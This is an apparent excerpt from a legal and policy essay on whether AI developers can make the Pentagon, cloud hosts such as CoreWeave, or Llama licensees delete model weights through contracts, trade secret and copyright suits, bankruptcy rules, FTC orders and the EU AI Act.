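The Pentagon had some reason to want the weights deleted, since it had called Claude a danger to its own systems and old weights would be useful to a thief. But it also had reasons to keep a copy for a while. Its auditors needed the model to look for hidden flaws, and its lawyers might have wanted to preserve it as evidence while the cases continued. Engineers commonly keep an old system until they are confident in its replacement. The Pentagon might also have thought it would use Claude again. On 4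 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. For these reasons, some copies quite likely remained for at least a few months after the Pentagon stopped using them.

Contractors had to make the same decision. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised companies to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that used Claude through a cloud service could stop by closing its account, but one with its own copy of the weights would also have to find and erase the files.

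### Why this was not a test of compelled deletion

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that Claude could be removed, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. The Pentagon wanted to replace it, and Amodei had offered to help. The district court noted that the Pentagon could have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Anthropic's products "with Anthropic's willing participation". More than six months after the first order, the Pentagon had not finished removing Claude. The episode is therefore good evidence of how long a large organisation takes to stop using a model when nobody is trying to keep it.

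The six-month transition came closest to testing whether a developer can force a holder to delete weights it wants to keep. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk but wanted to keep using Claude until it had a replacement, and Trump had threatened the company with prosecution if it did not cooperate. Anthropic was willing to continue, so nobody found out what would have happened if it had demanded its model back in March. On the evidence in the case, Anthropic could not have switched the copies off, and the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to refuse because it was using Claude in active operations.

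Suppose instead that the Pentagon had been using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it would have had to learn of this from a partner, a whistleblower or the press. It could then have complained to the contractor, gone to court or ended the agreement, but the copy would have kept working until the Pentagon or a contractor stopped it. Anthropic's best practical leverage would have been to withhold its next model. That threat would have grown stronger over time, because the Pentagon's copy, which could not improve, would have fallen further behind its rivals' models.

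## What do contracts say about returning or destroying weights?

Anthropic had no technical control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so it had only the rights its contracts gave it. A developer that wants a partner to erase a model would normally rely on a return-or-destroy clause, which requires one company to return or erase the other's material. Lawyers routinely put these clauses in confidentiality agreements to cover material such as business plans. For model weights, the duty to destroy matters more than the duty to return, because the developer already has its own copy.

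The most detailed public evidence comes from two 2025 contracts under which CoreWeave rents servers to two model developers, OpenAI and Meta. Each developer controls its own files and can delete them during the contract, and CoreWeave has clean-up duties after it ends. But developers that run their own models have the least need for a deletion clause. Much less is public about contracts in which another company runs the model, as AWS does on Bedrock.

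### What a return-or-destroy clause has to settle

The duty to destroy weights needs a trigger, which might be the contract's expiry, its termination by one side after a breach, or a written request. If the duty applies only when the contract ends, a developer has to break off the whole relationship to have one model erased, which could be very expensive. FTC staff found that the big cloud partnerships required developers to spend a large part of their partner's investment on that partner's cloud, and that exclusivity and other commitments could make it harder to leave. A developer in that position might tolerate an unsafe copy rather than lose the machines it needs to train its next model.

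A clause that lets the developer withdraw a single model by written notice avoids this problem. The cloud company would probably want limits on the clause, since its customers depend on the model. It might require the developer to give a safety reason, or to withdraw the model from every other seller too, to keep the developer from using the clause to steer customers to its own service. The companies would also have to agree who decides whether a safety reason is good enough.

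The parties to a contract also have to decide whether the duty to return or destroy weights covers backups and altered versions as well as the file the developer delivered. Fine-tuned versions are difficult because the customers who paid for them may not have agreed to any deletion clause. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate the answers of an existing model, are harder still. They need not contain any of the original's weights, so a duty to destroy "all copies" would probably miss them. A developer that wanted distilled models deleted would have to name them in the contract and then find a way to show where they came from.

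Deletion deadlines usually need to be longer for backups than for files in daily use. An operator can delete those files in minutes, but backup systems often store many customers' data together and discard it on a fixed schedule. Many confidentiality agreements therefore let the recipient keep backup or archive copies for a time, provided it keeps them secret. This exception, though sensible for old emails, can leave the recipient with a working copy of the weights. Contracts also commonly exempt anything the law requires a company to keep, such as evidence in a lawsuit.

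A list of storage locations, made before any files arrive, would make it easier to return or destroy weights. Under OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, a subcontractor that plans to store OpenAI's customers' data on its own systems must give OpenAI a plan at least 15 days in advance, covering storage locations, retention periods and the deletion process. The rule doesn't cover weights, but a developer could ask a cloud company for the same kind of plan before delivering a model.

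The developer then needs some reason to believe that the holder has complied. A certificate of destruction doesn't prove that the weights are gone, but it can be useful if it lists each location, the date and method of deletion, and the fingerprints of the files. Whoever signs it has a personal reason to check that the engineers looked everywhere. If the certificate is false, the developer also has a clearer complaint than if the holder had said nothing.

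An audit right lets the developer, or an inspector it appoints, check the certificate against the holder's records. For a cloud company, these might include server inventories, deletion logs and proof that it destroyed encryption keys. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* suggests that such records might establish little. Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had camera footage or tamper-proof logs of everyone who physically reached the machines running Claude. Even with those, he argued, Anthropic could hardly confirm that its partners had told the truth about where the servers were or what the cameras covered. This was an outsider's guess about theft during normal operation, but an auditor looking for a leftover copy would face the same difficulty. Audits are good at catching carelessness but much less likely to catch a holder determined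 to hide a file.

Some of these duties must survive the end of the contract, because otherwise the holder would have no duty to erase its copies afterward. The developer also needs the promise of secrecy to last as long as any copy exists, including one the holder has overlooked.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is money, which is a poor remedy for a failure to delete weights. A forgotten copy on a disconnected disk may cause no provable loss, while a leaked copy may cause a loss far above the limit on damages in most commercial contracts. The companies can agree in advance on a fixed sum for late deletion, or that the developer may ask a court to order the deletion itself, which the next section discusses.

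### An example from notice to certificate

Suppose a cloud company runs a developer's model under a contract that lasts until 31 December 2028. The developer may withdraw any model for safety reasons by written notice. The cloud company has 2 days to stop serving the model, 30 days to erase the live files and 90 days to erase the backups, all counted from the notice. It must deliver a certificate within 10 days of the last deadline.

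Suppose the developer finds a dangerous flaw on 1 March 2027 and sends its notice that day. By 3 March the cloud company must refuse new requests and unload the weights from its accelerators. Customers can then no longer use the model, so the ordinary risk of misuse ends before the files are erased. The company has until 31 March to erase them in every region, together with any fine-tuned versions the contract covers.

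The backups take longer. If the company makes one every night and keeps each for 60 days, the backup from 30 March expires on 29 May, one day before the deadline of 30 May. If it keeps backups for 90 days, the same backup lasts until 28 June, and the company would break its promise unless it deleted the backup early. The people negotiating the clause therefore need to know the backup schedule.

The certificate is due on 9 June 2027, 100 days after the notice. If a court had meanwhile ordered the company to preserve the model as evidence, the company would have to keep a copy. It should list that copy in the certificate, with its location and the reason for keeping it, because a claim of complete destruction would be false.

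If the contract had the same deadlines but required deletion only when it ended, the backups could remain until 31 March 2029, and the certificate would be due on 10 April 2029, 22 months later than under the safety clause. The cloud company could also keep selling the model until the end of 2028 unless the developer had some other right to stop it.

### CoreWeave's duties to OpenAI

The chief executives of CoreWeave and OpenAI signed the companies' *Master Services Agreement* on 7 and 8 May 2025. It covers "bare metal" servers, which are whole physical machines on which OpenAI manages its own software. Outsiders can read the agreement because US securities rules require public companies to file certain important contracts. It is otherwise confidential, and CoreWeave had to get OpenAI's consent before filing it.

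OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave never mentions model weights. It covers "Processed Customer Data", defined as files and other material "uploaded, created, modified, or stored" in the environment that OpenAI runs on CoreWeave's servers. Weights fit that definition. Because the definition depends on where material is stored, it also covers compressed, fine-tuned or distilled models that OpenAI makes on those servers, which avoids most arguments about altered versions. OpenAI owns all of this data. CoreWeave may store and reproduce it only during the agreement, and only to provide the service.

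CoreWeave's main deletion duty is a one-sentence promise of a "zero retention policy" in line with its security standards and subject to the law. This most naturally means that CoreWeave keeps none of OpenAI's files for itself, but the filed text does not define the phrase or set a deadline. The details may be in the exhibit on security standards, which CoreWeave listed in the filing but did not include. The duty continues after the agreement ends, as do CoreWeave's confidentiality duties.

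The agreement sets a more specific duty if CoreWeave terminates it, for instance because OpenAI has not paid. CoreWeave may then eventually sell the servers or set them up for another customer, but it must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information "before transferring or selling" any of them. That sentence does not mention servers that CoreWeave keeps and sets up for a new customer, although its confidentiality duties still apply to those. It also sets no date, so CoreWeave could leave an unsold server in a warehouse indefinitely without breaching this promise. OpenAI would have to rely on the zero retention policy for deletion in that case.

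OpenAI is unlikely to need either promise if the relationship ends in an orderly way. Whichever side terminates, CoreWeave must normally keep the service running for a transition period and give at least two weeks' written notice of when that period will end. OpenAI could use that time to copy what it needed, erase the disks and destroy its encryption keys. CoreWeave redacted the period's minimum and maximum length.

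However, CoreWeave may block OpenAI's access if OpenAI still hasn't paid undisputed fees after a warning period. If CoreWeave terminates the contract for non-payment, it has to provide the transition service only on a condition that it also redacted. If OpenAI were locked out before erasing its files, it would have to rely on CoreWeave's two promises.

The filed text does not require a certificate of destruction or grant a right to audit a deletion. OpenAI can ask for information about CoreWeave's security standards, and the contract recognises OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's defences by trying to break in. Such a test might show that an outsider could reach a server, but it would not show whether CoreWeave still had an old copy on a disconnected disk.

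The contract also lets OpenAI ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. The details are in the missing security exhibit, so it is unclear when OpenAI can do this or how fast CoreWeave must act. In an emergency, suspension could be more useful than deletion because it stops the model while leaving the evidence of what went wrong intact. OpenAI could normally stop its own software, but it might need CoreWeave's help if an intruder had taken over OpenAI's accounts.

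A loan document on Boardroom Alpha, a financial data site, refers to a separate master services agreement between CoreWeave and OpenAI, dated 7 March 2025 and later amended. The terms of the May agreement may therefore not apply to every OpenAI model on CoreWeave's machines. The May agreement's order forms for particular servers also take priority over its main text if the two conflict.

### Meta's right to ask for every copy

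CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, also from 2025, has a much clearer deletion clause. During the agreement, CoreWeave must let Meta delete its files using the functions the service provides. When the agreement expires or Meta's account closes, Meta may ask CoreWeave to "delete all Processed Customer Data (including existing copies)" from its systems. The agreement defines that data in almost the same way as OpenAI's contract, so the clause should cover any weights Meta stores with CoreWeave.

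CoreWeave may wait out a recovery period before acting on the request, which protects a customer that has closed an account by mistake. It must then delete the data "as soon as reasonably practicable". CoreWeave redacted the length of the recovery period and a few words after that phrase. Those words may contain a firm deadline. CoreWeave may keep data for longer if the law requires it. Meta must export anything it wants to keep before the agreement expires.

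Meta has to make a request to use this clause, but a second clause requires CoreWeave to "securely delete" Meta's data without a request, once CoreWeave has completed the services and no longer needs the data to provide them. CoreWeave would therefore still have a duty to delete if Meta forgot to ask. If the two companies disagreed about whether CoreWeave still needed the files, Meta could settle the matter by making a request under the first clause at the end of the agreement.

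Meta may also be able to demand deletion earlier. CoreWeave may retain Meta's data only as the contract provides or "as otherwise directed by Customer". Meta could argue that this lets it instruct CoreWeave at any time to delete a copy that Meta's own engineers could not reach, such as one in CoreWeave's backups. CoreWeave could reply that the clause on deletion gives the full procedure, and that Meta must either close the account or wait for the agreement to expire. The text supports Meta's argument reasonably well but does not settle the point. Even if CoreWeave is right, Meta may be able to close the account without ending the whole contract.

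The deletion clause does not require a certificate of deletion, but the exhibits on security and data protection, which form part of the contract, might require one or an audit. The clause on what survives the agreement says that "Sections" will survive but does not list any. A court would probably still enforce the duty to delete after expiry, since most of that duty can only apply then. The omission would be a bigger problem in a dispute years later over a less obvious duty.

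### What a failure to delete could cost CoreWeave

Meta has the clearer right to deletion, but OpenAI may have the better claim for damages. Both contracts limit how much each company can recover from the other, with exceptions for the most serious breaches, including breach of confidentiality. But the contracts differ on whether failing to delete a file counts as a breach of confidentiality.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave covers deletion in its sections on privacy and security. Under the contract, a breach of those sections is not a breach of the confidentiality section. A separate limit on liability, which CoreWeave redacted, applies instead. The contract also generally rules out claims for lost profits, which could well be the largest part of Meta's loss if a competitor obtained one of its unreleased models.

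OpenAI's contract has no such sentence. If CoreWeave kept a copy of OpenAI's weights, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave had breached its duty to use confidential information only as the agreement allows. The limit on damages would not apply to that claim, and OpenAI could also seek lost revenue. CoreWeave would answer that retention falls under the security standards, and that damages for breaching those are limited. OpenAI would have a stronger case if someone at CoreWeave had kept the files on purpose, because wilful misconduct removes the limit either way.

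Both developers would find it hard to put a figure on the harm from a copy nobody had used. These terms matter most after a leak, when deleting the landlord's copy no longer solves the problem.

### A licence for weights that anyone can download

The Llama 3 Community License, which Meta issued in April 2024, lets almost anyone download and use the weights for free on certain conditions. If a user breaks any of these conditions, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the Llama materials.

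This duty to destroy weights applies even to copies on machines that Meta does not control, but it arises only if the user breaches the licence. The licence gives Meta no general right to demand deletion just because it discovers that a model is dangerous. A company that followed every condition could keep its copy even if Meta stopped offering the model and publicly asked users to erase it.

The licence also leaves room for disagreement about whether a user must delete fine-tuned models. The user owns the modifications it makes, while Meta keeps its rights in the original. Since a fine-tuned Llama model consists largely of Meta's weights, Meta could reasonably insist that the user delete it. The user might claim to own the changes, but could hardly run them without the rest of the model.

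Enforcement is the greater problem, because Meta does not know where most of the copies are and the licence does not require users to certify that they have deleted theirs. The duty to delete could still matter for a large company that has built a product on Llama, because such a company is easy to find and has money to lose. It would have little effect on an anonymous user, who could also download the file again from someone else.

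### When can the developer demand deletion?

The three texts differ on whether the developer has to wait for the contract to end before it can have the weights returned or destroyed, which is the most important question when a model is unsafe.

| Text | While the contract runs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | OpenAI can delete its own files for any reason. The filed text gives it no express right to make CoreWeave erase a particular copy on request | CoreWeave must follow its zero retention policy, and must clear servers before selling them if it was the one to terminate |
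| CoreWeave and Meta | Meta can delete its own files for any reason, and can argue that CoreWeave must follow an instruction to stop keeping others | Meta can ask for deletion of all copies. CoreWeave must delete unneeded data even without a request |
| Llama 3 licence | Meta cannot demand deletion from a user who follows the conditions | After Meta terminates for breach, the user must delete the model and stop using it |

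None of the three contracts gives the developer a right to demand deletion for safety reasons. OpenAI and Meta hardly need one at CoreWeave, because they can erase their own files there without giving a reason. Under the Llama licence, however, the user holds the weights, and may still use and keep its copy if Meta wants it deleted for safety reasons alone.

A developer could negotiate a safety clause with a cloud company that runs the model itself, because the company is a known business with one contract, whereas this is impossible with millions of anonymous downloaders. But the developer cannot log in and delete the files, as OpenAI can at CoreWeave. The wording of these contracts therefore matters much more than the wording of a server lease, and most of it is not public.

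### The contracts that outsiders cannot read

Some of Anthropic's contracts are available because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must submit before such a sale. The filing came with 33 exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). They include five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, two office leases, a credit agreement and a lease of chips. Rijo's list includes no contract for hosting Claude or distributing it to customers.

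Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. The rule Anthropic cites lets a company omit information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material, meaning roughly that it would not matter to a reasonable investor. CoreWeave relied on the same grounds for its redactions. A deadline for erasing old weights could easily be immaterial to investors but decisive for someone trying to withdraw a model. The redactions are not evidence that such a deadline exists, and most of the omissions Rijo describes concern prices, revenue targets and computing capacity.

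The other major agreements are secret or only partly public. They include Microsoft's current contract with OpenAI, Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and most of the Pentagon's deals with AI suppliers. Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract has been superseded, so even if it had a deletion clause, that would not establish what Microsoft must do now. A later section covers the US government's standard contract clauses.

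These agreements may not contain an ordinary return-or-destroy clause, even though most confidentiality agreements do. A partner that has paid for years of access has a strong reason to refuse any clause that lets the developer take the model back early. The developer has an equally strong reason to ask for one, particularly if it expects its models to become more dangerous. The outcome depends on how badly each side needed the deal at the time, and the public terms do not show which side prevailed.

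Anthropic might hesitate to use such a right even if it had one, because the companies that supply its computing power also finance it. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. Withdrawing a popular model from Google Cloud and other sellers would reduce Anthropic's revenue, at least until customers moved to a replacement. If Anthropic then missed a target, it could lose money it needed to build the replacement, or receive it late.

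## Could a court or regulator make a company delete its copy?

If a contract requires a cloud company to erase a developer's model when the contract ends, and the company refuses, the developer has to go to court because it cannot enter the cloud company's accounts. In the United States, the developer could sue for breach of contract, misuse of a trade secret or copyright infringement, and would probably bring every claim the facts supported. Regulators have some powers to order a deletion or recall, but they direct those orders at the company that broke the rules or put the model on the market, which may not be the company that holds the files.

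### Suing on the contract

The developer has to prove that the contract required deletion, that it met its own obligations, and that the holder did not delete. That should be fairly easy if the clause is clear. Getting a court to order the deletion is harder, because American courts usually make a company that breaks a contract pay damages. They order it to do what it promised (specific performance) only if money would be inadequate. A buyer whose supplier fails to deliver steel can buy steel elsewhere and claim the extra cost, so a judge has no need to force the delivery.

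Deletion is a good candidate for a court order instead of damages, because the developer can't pay anyone else to erase the holder's copy and a leak would be impossible to reverse. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts now apply much more widely, the Supreme Court required anyone seeking a permanent injunction to show irreparable injury, that money would not repair it, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. A developer that wants a dangerous model deleted has a strong argument on the public interest. The contract can also state that failure to delete would cause irreparable harm, which judges give some weight but do not have to accept.

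The holder would probably answer that its copy is secure, so the developer has lost nothing, and that its customers would suffer if the model disappeared. It might also rely on an exception for backups or evidence, or claim that the developer broke the contract first.

A court can act within days in an emergency. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. A preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, usually takes weeks or months to get, and the developer has to show it is likely to win. A final judgment often takes more than a year, before any appeal.

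A court is unlikely to order deletion early in a case, because nobody could undo it if the holder later won. The court may even forbid deletion. In April 2026, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), a federal judge in California barred the defendants in a dispute between two AI data companies from "using, disclosing or destroying" the disputed information. A similar order against a cloud company would immediately stop it from running the model but leave the weights on its disks while the case continued.

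A holder that disobeys an order risks fines or other penalties for contempt. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a July ruling against a former employee and the employee's new company. A court had barred them from using the old employer's information or AI tools built with it, and a magistrate judge found that they had violated the order by continuing to operate their AI agents. A cloud company that left a model running after a similar order would probably be violating it too.

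### When keeping a copy becomes misuse of a trade secret

Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed frontier model fit this definition well. Publishing them ends the protection, but sharing them with a partner who has a duty to keep them secret does not.

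The developer also has to prove misappropriation, which under federal law means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. The cloud company acquired the weights properly, because the developer supplied them. The developer has a good case if the company keeps selling the model after its licence has ended, since that is use without consent, but a weaker one if the company only stores the file, because storage is not obviously use.

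The developer could then argue that future misuse is likely. The federal trade secret statute, *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* in the U.S. Code, lets a court prevent "actual or threatened misappropriation" and require a company to take steps to protect the secret. A court could reasonably count deletion as one of those steps. But in exceptional circumstances, where an injunction would be unfair, the court can let the holder keep using the secret if it pays a reasonable royalty. A cloud company with thousands of customers who depended on the model might well ask for that arrangement.

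Trade secret law may help a developer that cannot calculate its loss. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports a case in which the plaintiff could not separate the value of its secrets from the rest of the defendant's revenue. The appeals court upheld a refusal to award damages, but the plaintiff kept its injunction. The law also covers what an American company does abroad, so a US cloud company could not avoid a claim by moving the weights to a data centre in Ireland. The developer must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. Continuing misuse counts as one claim, so it does not extend the deadline.

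It can be difficult to hold a company responsible for what its staff do. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because xAI had made no allegations about OpenAI's own conduct. If an engineer at a cloud company took home a private copy of a model, the developer might have to sue the engineer instead of the company, unless it had evidence that the company was involved.

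### Seizing the files without warning

In extraordinary circumstances, the same statute lets a judge quickly order federal officers to seize a trade secret, before the party holding it knows about the case. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days unless those affected agree to another date. But the judge must make eight findings before ordering the seizure, and several would be very difficult to make in a dispute between a developer and an established partner.

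The developer would have to show that the holder would evade an ordinary court order and, if warned, would destroy, move or hide the weights or otherwise put them out of the court's reach. Both seem hard to show about a large public company that has openly refused to delete a model and is ready to argue the point in court. The developer must also show that the holder took the secret by improper means or conspired to do so. Breaching a duty of secrecy can count as improper means, but a partner that received the files legitimately and kept them secret could argue that it had breached no such duty.

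Customers' interests would be another obstacle. A court could order a seizure only if going without one would harm the developer substantially more than the seizure would harm third parties, and the order must interrupt third parties' business as little as possible. The developer must also put up money in case the seizure is wrongful, and customers who lost business through a wrongful seizure could sue the developer for more than that amount.

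Judges rarely grant these orders. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) found very few reported cases in the statute's first five years, though others may have remained under seal. Courts usually decided that a restraining order was enough. The successful applications mostly involved people who had lied, hidden files or ignored earlier orders. In one, a former employee had disguised a stolen contact list by changing its file name and type, and then failed to appear in court. US marshals took two files from the employee's laptop.

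Even after that seizure, the files were not destroyed immediately. The court returned them to the employer and told it to keep them for a year in case the employee wanted to challenge the seizure. In another case, officers could copy the defendants' computers but had to leave the machines behind. Seizure might therefore suit a case where someone is about to take a stolen drive abroad, but it would be a poor way to remove a thousand loaded copies from a cloud company's servers, especially if the developer did not know where they were.

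### Does copyright protect weights at all?

Copyright law gives courts the clearest power to have copies destroyed. Under 17 U.S.C. §§ 502 and 503, a court can forbid further infringement, impound copies while a case is pending, and order their destruction in its final judgment. Impoundment and destruction can apply to copies "made or used" in violation of the owner's rights. According to the congressional report on the law, Congress chose those words so that courts could deal with copies acquired lawfully and then used to infringe. That would include a file the developer itself had delivered. Instead of destruction, the court can order another reasonable remedy, such as giving the copies to the copyright owner.

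The developer would have to prove that it owned a valid copyright and that the holder had infringed it. It would normally have to apply to register the copyright before suing. Storing a file does not infringe copyright, but running a model loads its weights into a computer's memory, and American courts have treated loading a program this way as making a copy. The developer's claim would therefore again be stronger against a company still running the model.

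The developer might fail at the first step. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases, mainly because American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to prompting an image generator, which the US Copyright Office has said often gives the user too little control over the result to count as its author.

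They also think weights are too functional to be copyrighted. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not a procedure, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn an input into an output.

The best objection to Henderson and Lemley is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. A holder that copies weights takes the whole file, much as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. That seems right for most of the numbers. A developer could still argue that years of human decisions about data and training amount to authorship, and no American court appears to have settled this.

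Developments since 2024 have mostly favoured Henderson and Lemley's view. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, though that case concerned a picture. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practice guide for lawyers, places weights under trade secret law and reserves copyright for code and other expressive material. The uncertainty alone could lead a court to refuse a preliminary injunction, because the developer has to show that it will probably win.

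Two ways around the problem look weak. The developer could claim copyright in the inference code, which people write, but the holder could run the same weights with different software. The developer could also argue that the weights contain its own copyrighted works, which the model has memorised. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer would want to make this argument, because authors suing AI companies use it to claim that the models are illegal copies.

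Copyright holders whose work was used to train a model could conceivably get a court to order deletions that the developer could not. When the New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its articles. The newspaper's copyright in its articles is not in doubt, and because Microsoft was a defendant, an order could cover its copies as well as OpenAI's. The court would first have to find that the models themselves infringe. A British ruling involving the picture agency Getty suggests that they do not, at least if they do not store the works they learned from, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. When Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy pirated books it had downloaded, but not its models.

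The weakness of copyright could affect the contract claim too. Henderson and Lemley note that some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, because federal copyright law overrides the state law on which the contract depends. But in March 2026 a federal court in California read this rule more narrowly and held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's state-law claims against Anthropic over AI training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). A negotiated promise to keep a file secret and then erase it also goes well beyond a ban on copying, so it should be safer from this challenge than the standard terms of use that Henderson and Lemley mainly discuss.

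*The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, an article in *The Leaflet*, argues that contract drafting is the last real line of defence because copyright and trade secret law are both hard to apply to weights. For closed models, that seems too pessimistic about trade secret law. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, but trade secret law can also reach an outsider that knowingly receives the weights from a partner who had no right to pass them on.

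The table compares the claims against a holder that refuses to delete.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Likely defence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The contract required deletion, and money is not enough | An exception applies, or damages would be enough | Days for an order to stop using the model; often over a year for deletion |
| Trade secret injunction | The weights are secret, and the holder has misused them or threatens to | The holder has a licence, or is only storing the file | About the same |
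| Trade secret seizure | The holder used improper means and would evade an ordinary order | It obeys court orders, and customers would suffer | Possibly days, but the court takes custody of the files |
| Copyright infringement | The weights have a human author, and the holder copied them without permission | Copyright does not protect weights | Impounding is possible once the case begins; destruction only in the final judgment |

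### If the holder has a valid licence

A partner whose licence is still running has a much better defence. The licence lets it keep and use the weights, so it is not infringing copyright, misusing a trade secret or breaking the contract. Under the terms announced so far, OpenAI would face this defence if it tried to make Microsoft delete a released model before Microsoft's licence ends. The developer would have to show that the contract lets it withdraw the model, or that the partner had broken a term important enough to end the licence.

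Henderson and Lemley explain that copyright law divides license terms into conditions, which limit the permission itself, and covenants, which are separate promises. A licensee that ignores a condition can lose its permission and become an infringer, but if it breaks a covenant, the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's post-AGI models come with "safety guardrails". If these are a condition of the licence, OpenAI could argue that Microsoft has no licence to run such a model without them. If they are only a promise, Microsoft may owe damages for breaking it but still have a right to the model, unless the contract lets OpenAI terminate for that breach.

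A partner with a valid licence may also sue a developer that tries to cancel it. The partner could ask a judge to order the developer not to interfere, arguing that its products depend on the model and that money could not make up for losing it. To keep the weights, the partner would rely on the same tests for an injunction that help a developer recover its weights from a former partner.

### A licence can survive the developer's bankruptcy

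American bankruptcy law goes further and protects some licensees even if the developer goes bankrupt. A trustee, who manages a bankrupt company's affairs for its creditors, can reject many of its unfinished contracts. In 1985 an appeals court allowed a bankrupt company to end a licence in this way, and companies that depended on licensed technology feared losing access to it. Congress responded with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

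If the trustee rejects a licence, the licensee can treat it as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term and any extension the licence already entitles it to take. If it keeps its rights, it must continue paying royalties and give up certain claims against the bankrupt company, and the trustee must not interfere. The protection covers any "embodiment" of the intellectual property, which would naturally include a file of weights. Congress also included trade secrets, so a licensee would probably qualify even if copyright did not protect the weights.

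Suppose a developer goes bankrupt in 2029, and a partner has a copy of the weights and a licence through 2032. The partner could keep using the model for about three more years. If the partner had never collected a copy that the contract entitled it to, it could ask the trustee for one in writing. But the law would not make the trustee improve the model or fix its flaws. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* explains that the licensee's rights stay as they were just before the bankruptcy began and do not extend to anything created later.

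A company that only buys access to a model gets much less protection from section 365(n), which applies to licences. Apple's deal with Google would be a difficult case if, as reported, the companies set it up as a cloud-computing contract, because a court would have to decide whether Apple had also received a right to Google's technology.

The safety risk is that a model could stay in use after the people who understood it had left. A trustee's main duty is to recover money for creditors, so a licence that brings in royalties is valuable to the trustee. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, there might be no developer left with the knowledge or funds to press for its removal.

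If a company holding a copy goes bankrupt, an automatic stay generally stops others from seizing its property or continuing lawsuits against it without the bankruptcy court's permission. A developer trying to recover its weights from a bankrupt data-centre company might have to wait for that permission, and would want to make sure that nobody sold the disks in the meantime.

### When the FTC orders a company to delete a model

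The FTC has required companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. The photo app company Everalbum agreed to do so in 2021, and WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 in a case over a children's health app. Both were consumer protection cases, and neither involved a developer trying to recover a model.

The agency's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more relevant, because it involved copies held by other companies. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Two outside companies had helped Rite Aid build its database of faces. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to "direct third parties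 to delete" them. A federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to a later FTC document.

HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos, and 60 days to identify everyone who had received them and tell those recipients to delete them too. According to HIPAA Journal, the instruction to third parties covered photos and videos, while the FTC's announcement also includes algorithms.

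The order therefore applied to other companies' copies only through Rite Aid, which had to send the instruction. The recipients were not defendants. A court order normally binds the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly help them violate it. A supplier that kept an algorithm for its own business might not fall into any of those groups, and the FTC would then have had to bring a separate case against it.

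A similar order against an AI developer would presumably leave the same gap. If the FTC found that OpenAI had trained a model on illegally collected data, it could try to make OpenAI delete its own copies and also tell Microsoft and AWS to delete theirs. Both partners would take that instruction much more seriously with a regulator behind it, and either might worry that the FTC would pursue it next. But the instruction would not by itself cancel Microsoft's licence.

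A developer cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC could not act just because a holder had broken a private contract. It would need evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice, such as a cloud company publicly promising to erase retired models and secretly keeping them, which might qualify.

### Recalling a model under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission has a power that fits general-purpose models more closely. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, the Commission may ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. It may also ask the provider to take measures to reduce a serious risk across the EU, or to comply with its obligations.

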